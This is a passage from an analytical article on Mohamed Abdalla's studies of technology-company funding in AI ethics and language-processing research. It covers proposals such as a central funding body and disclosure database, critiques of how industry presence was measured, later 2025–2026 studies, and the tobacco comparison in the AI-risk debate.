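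Most of the benefit would come from the ban on company ties, which a university could impose without moving anyone to a separate department. A separate department might make the ban easier to enforce and protect its members from colleagues who depend on company grants, but it would also put them further from the engineers whose work they hope to change. If the ban covered past ties, staffing would be a problem, since the survey could confirm only one AI ethics professor at the four universities who had none. Abdalla, a former Google intern, would not qualify either. A ban on current ties would be much more practical, but it would not address the exposure to Silicon Valley's values that worries him.

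Abdalla said a common criticism, including from someone "pretty high up" whom he would not name, was that people know who pays them. These critics thought it unfair to assume that researchers with company funding cannot criticise the company, and said that several of these companies' researchers do criticise their employer's technology. Abdalla replied that knowing about a conflict does not remove its effect, that research in other fields shows funding has a bad influence, and that he saw no reason to think AI ethicists are less corruptible than other ethicists.

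The critics are right that funding does not silence everyone. Gebru would have been a good example until December 2020, but her exit suggests that an employee's freedom to criticise has limits. And the field as a whole can shift even if some people in it remain critical, which is Abebe's point. Abdalla's reply still depends on the analogy with other industries, and he was probably wrong that trust in disclosure is "a uniquely computer science phenomenon". Goldberg's article, subtitled "Why disclosure should not be a priority in addressing conflicts of interest", would have had little purpose if people in health had already stopped relying on disclosure.

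### Who gives up the money first

Abdalla does not ask individual researchers to refuse company money, because they would lose out to those who accept it. He told Williams that many academics care about the issue, but that "whoever acts first is most likely to get harmed". The solution therefore has to bind everyone at once, through legislation, a funding body or an agreement among the leading universities.

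This reasoning works if most academics would prefer that everyone gave up the money and are only afraid to go first, because an agreement would then give them what they want. But if many of them think the money does no harm, as Abdalla's remarks to *The Register* suggest, they have no reason to sign one, and he would first have to persuade them that the money is harmful.

Abdalla suggested, among other things, a central body to manage industry funding for elite universities. Companies would presumably pay into a common pool and other people would choose the projects, so applicants would no longer have to please a company's reviewers. This would address the influence at the center of Abdalla's theory while keeping the money in research. The pool could still shrink if companies disliked the results, and they might give less anyway once a grant no longer helped them recruit students. The Vector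 Institute already combines public and company money, and the brothers complain that it has kept quiet about its funders. Abdalla said a central body could be created, but he was "not an optimist" about whether it would be, and he expected senior computer scientists with close ties to industry to resist it.

He also wanted governments to replace some of the industry money. He told the Future of Life Institute that research budgets had not kept pace with the amount of research, probably in part because technology companies did not pay their fair share of tax. He was less sure about regulation. He thought rules for specific technologies would become outdated too quickly, and suggested a public body that would sue companies when they violated social norms. By April 2021 he was predicting a new regulator with expert staff and the power to demand companies' secret code and data, though he feared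 that industry would co-opt it. He thought the European Union might be ready to act, but that the United States and Canada were too afraid of harming their technology sectors.

### The race with China

Lucas Perry, who interviewed Abdalla for the Future of Life Institute, asked about the common argument that any such regulation would slow American companies and help China win the race to build more powerful AI. Abdalla called this "the Eric Schmidt argument", after Google's former chief executive. He offered several possible replies without saying which he believed.

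He began by granting that the two countries are racing towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. If Google, Facebook and Huawei were racing to build nuclear weapons, he said, any government would nationalise the work or take close control of it rather than leave them alone until they had finished. Someone who believes in the race should therefore want more regulation, though of a different kind.

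He then accused the companies of inconsistency for seeking freedom from regulation on grounds of national security while opposing the Trump administration's limits on visas for skilled foreign workers. He pointed out that the American aerospace industry faces restrictions on hiring foreigners because its work is sensitive. He argued that the companies should accept similar limits if AI is equally sensitive, and otherwise stop appealing to national security.

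The nuclear comparison is a good answer to the claim that the race rules out all regulation. It is less effective against the narrower view that Perry put to him, that rules to keep secrets from China are good and rules that slow the technology down are bad. Someone with that view could welcome state control and still oppose, say, a requirement to test systems for bias. The charge of inconsistency is a weaker argument, because a country in a race may gain more from foreign talent than it loses through leaks. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, was extremely sensitive, and it relied heavily on scientists who had fled Europe.

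## Measuring industry presence in language research (2023–2026)

Abdalla next studied his own field, natural language processing. In *The Elephant in the Room* (2023), Abdalla, Wahle and colleagues measured how many of the field's authors work for technology companies or have taken their money. The seven authors, based in Canada, Germany and France, published the paper at ACL, the field's main conference.

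The team used two methods. The first was an automated search of 78,187 papers in the ACL Anthology, an online archive that goes back to 1965. The search counted a paper if at least one author gave an affiliation with one of the 100 largest technology companies on a New York Stock Exchange list. For the second, the team randomly chose one author from each paper at ACL 2022, 701 people in all, and searched their CVs and websites by hand for employers, internships, and grants or awards from companies. The team also emailed everyone to let them opt out, as European privacy law requires. Nine people withdrew and the team could not reach 11 others, which left 681.

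In the automated count, the share of papers with a large technology company among their affiliations rose from 5% in 2017 to 14% in 2022. The share was higher at the top conferences. At ACL it rose from 5% in 2013–2015 to 20% in 2019–2021, and at EMNLP it reached about a quarter.

Based on their CVs, 66% of faculty with information online had received industry funding at some point (72% in the United States, 69% in China and 38% in Europe). Among students, 74% had held a company scholarship or internship (81% in the United States, 75% in China and 65% in Europe). Abdalla and his co-authors wondered whether younger Europeans were becoming more dependent on industry than their professors. The figures are a poor guide to this because internships count toward the student figure but not the faculty figure.

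### How good the counts are

The 14% almost certainly understates industry's overall presence. The company list leaves out OpenAI and Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models, because neither was publicly traded. The team preferred a ready-made list to avoid bias in choosing companies by hand. In *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, Bosten and Kleinberg (2025) later counted authors from any for-profit company in 58,687 papers from the same archive and got 36% for 2022.

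The automated matching also made mistakes. It ranked York University in Toronto above New York University by citations, presumably because the program found "York University" inside "New York University". The paper also states that Microsoft had an author on 12% of all papers, which cannot be right if all companies together had authors on only 5% of papers in 2017 and 14% in 2022. The 12% is probably Microsoft's share of company papers. Neither mistake casts much doubt on the upward trend, since Bosten and Kleinberg also found a rise from 2018.

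The CV data have a different problem, which is inconsistent labelling. When another author relabelled 20 of the researchers as a check, the two sets of labels agreed 85% of the time on whether someone had any company grant and 71% on whether they had any company internship. For the exact list of companies, agreement fell to 54% for grants and 43% for internships. Most disagreements happened because one person found the information and the other wrote "unknown", so the team mostly relied on the yes-or-no labels.

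Abdalla and his co-authors also classed professors who listed no grants as unknown and, as in the 2020 survey, left the unknowns out of the percentages. The 66% is therefore too high if professors with company money are more likely to post their grants, and too low if they are more likely to hide them. The researchers acknowledged that the bias could run either way. They published the data behind the automated count, but nobody else can use the CV data to settle the question, because they withheld them for privacy and planned to delete them six months after publication.

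Even so, this is better measurement than the 2020 survey. It covers researchers in many countries rather than professors at four North American universities, and half of it can be checked. The paper is also much more cautious. It makes no comparison with tobacco, cites evidence that industry-funded academics publish more, and leaves open whether the companies' presence does good or harm. But the wider sample does not single out AI ethics, and a high rate of company funding among machine translation researchers has little bearing on whether companies have influenced their critics.

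### The proposed database and public computing

*The Elephant in the Room* ends with two main proposals. The first is a central database of all financial ties between researchers and companies, modelled on ORCID, which gives each researcher a permanent identifier. The Abdalla brothers had already asked researchers to post their funding histories online. With a single database, investigators would not have to search hundreds of websites and could notice missing entries more easily. But if researchers filled it in themselves, they could leave out some of their ties, and the database would be incomplete unless companies also had to report their payments.

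The second is publicly controlled computing for research that needs huge infrastructure, possibly paid for by taxes on industry. It would address a kind of dependence that the 2020 survey did not measure. A professor who has never taken a company grant may still lack the computing power to train a large language model, and so have to study one that a company built. Public computing would help with that, but not with dependence on grants or internships.

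Will Aitken of Queen's University in Ontario, Abdalla and two colleagues tried to measure this dependence in *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (2023). Aitken was the first and corresponding author and Abdalla the second, so it would be wrong to treat the paper as mainly Abdalla's, although it relies on his earlier data.

Aitken and his co-authors randomly sampled 100 of the 829 papers at EMNLP 2022 and found that 44 had at least one author from a for-profit company. They then identified each paper's most important citations: the datasets it used, the pre-trained models it built on, and the earlier results it tried to beat. Eighty-seven of the 100 papers used at least one pre-trained model, and companies had produced nearly all of these models. In every category, most cited works from 2022 had an industry author. Across the whole archive, 13.3% of that year's papers had one, so the team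 concluded that industry's share of important citations was at least three times the expected share.

That comparison exaggerates the gap. The 13.3% comes from the automated search for 100 large companies, whereas the team classified the cited works by hand and counted any for-profit company. A majority looks much less surprising next to the 44% in their own sample or Bosten and Kleinberg's 36%. The same mismatch affects their remark that industry's share of EMNLP papers had risen from 24% in 2019–2021 to 44%. The finding about pre-trained models is stronger evidence of reliance because it does not depend on the baseline.

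Reliance is also different from capture, which they define as a company using its influence to change the direction or findings of research. They wrote that their work is "not proof of industry capture", and that proof would require showing that industry had led researchers to ask different questions or discuss their results differently. They asked conferences to make authors list every source of funding and to tag each paper as publicly funded, privately funded or both.

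### Industry's share since 2022

Later studies disagree about whether industry's presence is still growing, partly because they count different things. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025), Gnewuch and Ruas looked for companies in the funding acknowledgements of about 49,800 papers from ten AI conferences. Two of Abdalla's co-authors on *The Elephant in the Room* worked on this study. In *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026), Maganur and Kejriwal used a language model to classify the affiliations on AI preprints.

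| Study | What it counts | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|
| Abdalla and colleagues | Language papers with an author from a large technology company | 5% (2017), 14% (2022) |
| Bosten and Kleinberg | Language papers with an author from any for-profit company | 36% (2022), over a third (2024) |
| Gnewuch and Ruas | AI conference papers that acknowledge company funding | 4% (2016), 11% (2020), 9% (2022) |
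| Maganur and Kejriwal | AI preprints with a company affiliation, among those classified | 38% (2021), 35% (2025) |

The small fall in the last row may not be real. Maganur and Kejriwal had to leave more than a third of the 2025 preprints unclassified, and they checked a sample of 50 unclassified papers from each year by hand. If the other unclassified papers resemble those samples, industry's share barely changed, from about 35% in 2021 to 36% in 2025.

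Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, found a clearer decline. Across 56,800 papers at five leading AI conferences, the share of experimental papers with an industry author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and then fell, though it was still higher in 2024 than in 2014. However, *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) reports that collaboration with industry has risen in most subfields, especially fast in computer vision between 2020 and 2024. On balance, the steep growth Abdalla measured up to 2022 does not seem to have continued across AI as a whole.

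Companies can matter as much as before even when their publishing levels off, because paper counts miss much of the movement of researchers into industry. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, linked publications to US Census employment records for 42,000 AI researchers. The share working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019, while industry's share of AI papers rose only from 27% to 32%. The rate at which AI researchers left universities also rose, from 2.2% to 3.4% a year, over the 2010s and into the early 2020s. Three years after leaving, the number of papers they published had fallen by about 64% relative to academics who had moved between universities. The 68% overstates the share at technology companies, however, because "industry" here covers every employer outside higher education, including hospitals.

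Counts of language papers can also miss work published outside the field's own conferences. Jurgens (2026) reports in *The Future of NLP May Not Be at NLP Conferences* that established language researchers published nearly 80% of their work at ACL and its sister venues until 2020, but only 63% by 2025. Much of the rest now goes to general machine learning conferences. If company researchers moved to other venues faster than professors did, a count based on the ACL Anthology would understate industry's presence by more each year.

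### The missing test and the missing disclosures

None of these studies tests whether company money changes what researchers conclude, and no study appears to have done so for papers on AI ethics or safety. Gnewuch and Ruas come closest to measuring an effect of funding, but they measured citations. Between 2018 and 2022, 12% of industry-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of unfunded papers. Companies may help papers get noticed, or they may fund people whose work would have been noticed anyway.

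Their paper also misdescribes one of the Abdallas' figures when repeating it. It presents the 59% from the 2020 search as a share of papers on ethics in "top AI journals", but the sample was 17 commentaries in *Nature* and *Science*.

A proper test now looks feasible. Bosten and Kleinberg suggest comparing papers the same author wrote before and after joining a company, and they have released a version of their dataset with the full text of the papers. This comparison would address the objection that companies hire people who already agree with them, but it would not rule out that someone changed their mind before taking the job. The harder problem is finding enough papers on ethics. Aitken's EMNLP sample had only three among its 100 papers, so a researcher would have to look for more at other conferences.

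Disclosure is a simpler matter, but the language conferences have also been slow to make progress on it. In 2024, *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* set out three options for computing conferences: ban papers whose authors have certain financial interests, require authors to disclose those interests, or let authors decide whether to disclose them. In February 2025, Bosten and Kleinberg pointed out that ACL still did not require a conflict-of-interest statement, even though the same authors must provide one when they publish in academic journals. They proposed a short statement or a checkbox at submission. It is unclear whether ACL has since adopted either. A checkbox would take almost no effort and would make studies like Abdalla's far easier.

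### The tobacco comparison in the debate on AI risk

Abdalla had dropped the comparison with tobacco from his own measurements, but others revived it in 2023, when warnings that AI might cause human extinction made headlines. Max Tegmark sent the Grey Hoodie paper to David Sirota after they discussed the danger on the podcast *Lever Time*. Tegmark compared the situation to the film *Don't Look Up*, in which experts promote the benefits of an approaching comet instead of raising the alarm. Sirota thought the paper helped explain why experts were doing the same with AI. That May, Jacobin published a version of an article making the tobacco comparison, *Big Tech Is Taking Cues From Big Tobacco’s Playbook*, which brought it to a larger audience.

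Sirota introduced the 58% and 97% figures with the words "Their proof is in the data". But the survey recorded which professors had received money, not their views on catastrophic risk. Both percentages also describe AI ethics faculty, who are odd examples of academics who ignore AI's dangers. Sirota did include the brothers' point that influence needs no deliberate manipulation, but ended the article by calling the whole thing "Big Tech's strategy".

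*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) uses the comparison more carefully. It argues that an industry facing regulation has an interest in casting doubt on the evidence of risk, and it supports the worry about conflicts of interest with a specific case. A 2024 article on evidence-based AI policy had 17 authors, five of whom had ties to for-profit companies that the article did not disclose. The five included Meta's vice-president of AI research and co-founders of several AI start-ups, all companies that new rules might affect. The article was addressed to policymakers, the readers the Abdallas were most worried about. The ties do not show that its advice was wrong, or that the five would have written anything different without them.

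### Abdalla's move into medicine

By the time *The Elephant in the Room* came out, Abdalla was at the Institute for Better Health, a Canadian research institute. He then moved to the University of Alberta, where he works on clinical AI. He has also measured who publishes in medicine. In 2022, he and Moustafa, with four colleagues, published two studies of the leading medical journals *JAMA* and *The New England Journal of Medicine*. One analysed the full text of their articles, and the other examined how few of their authors were women, Black or Hispanic.
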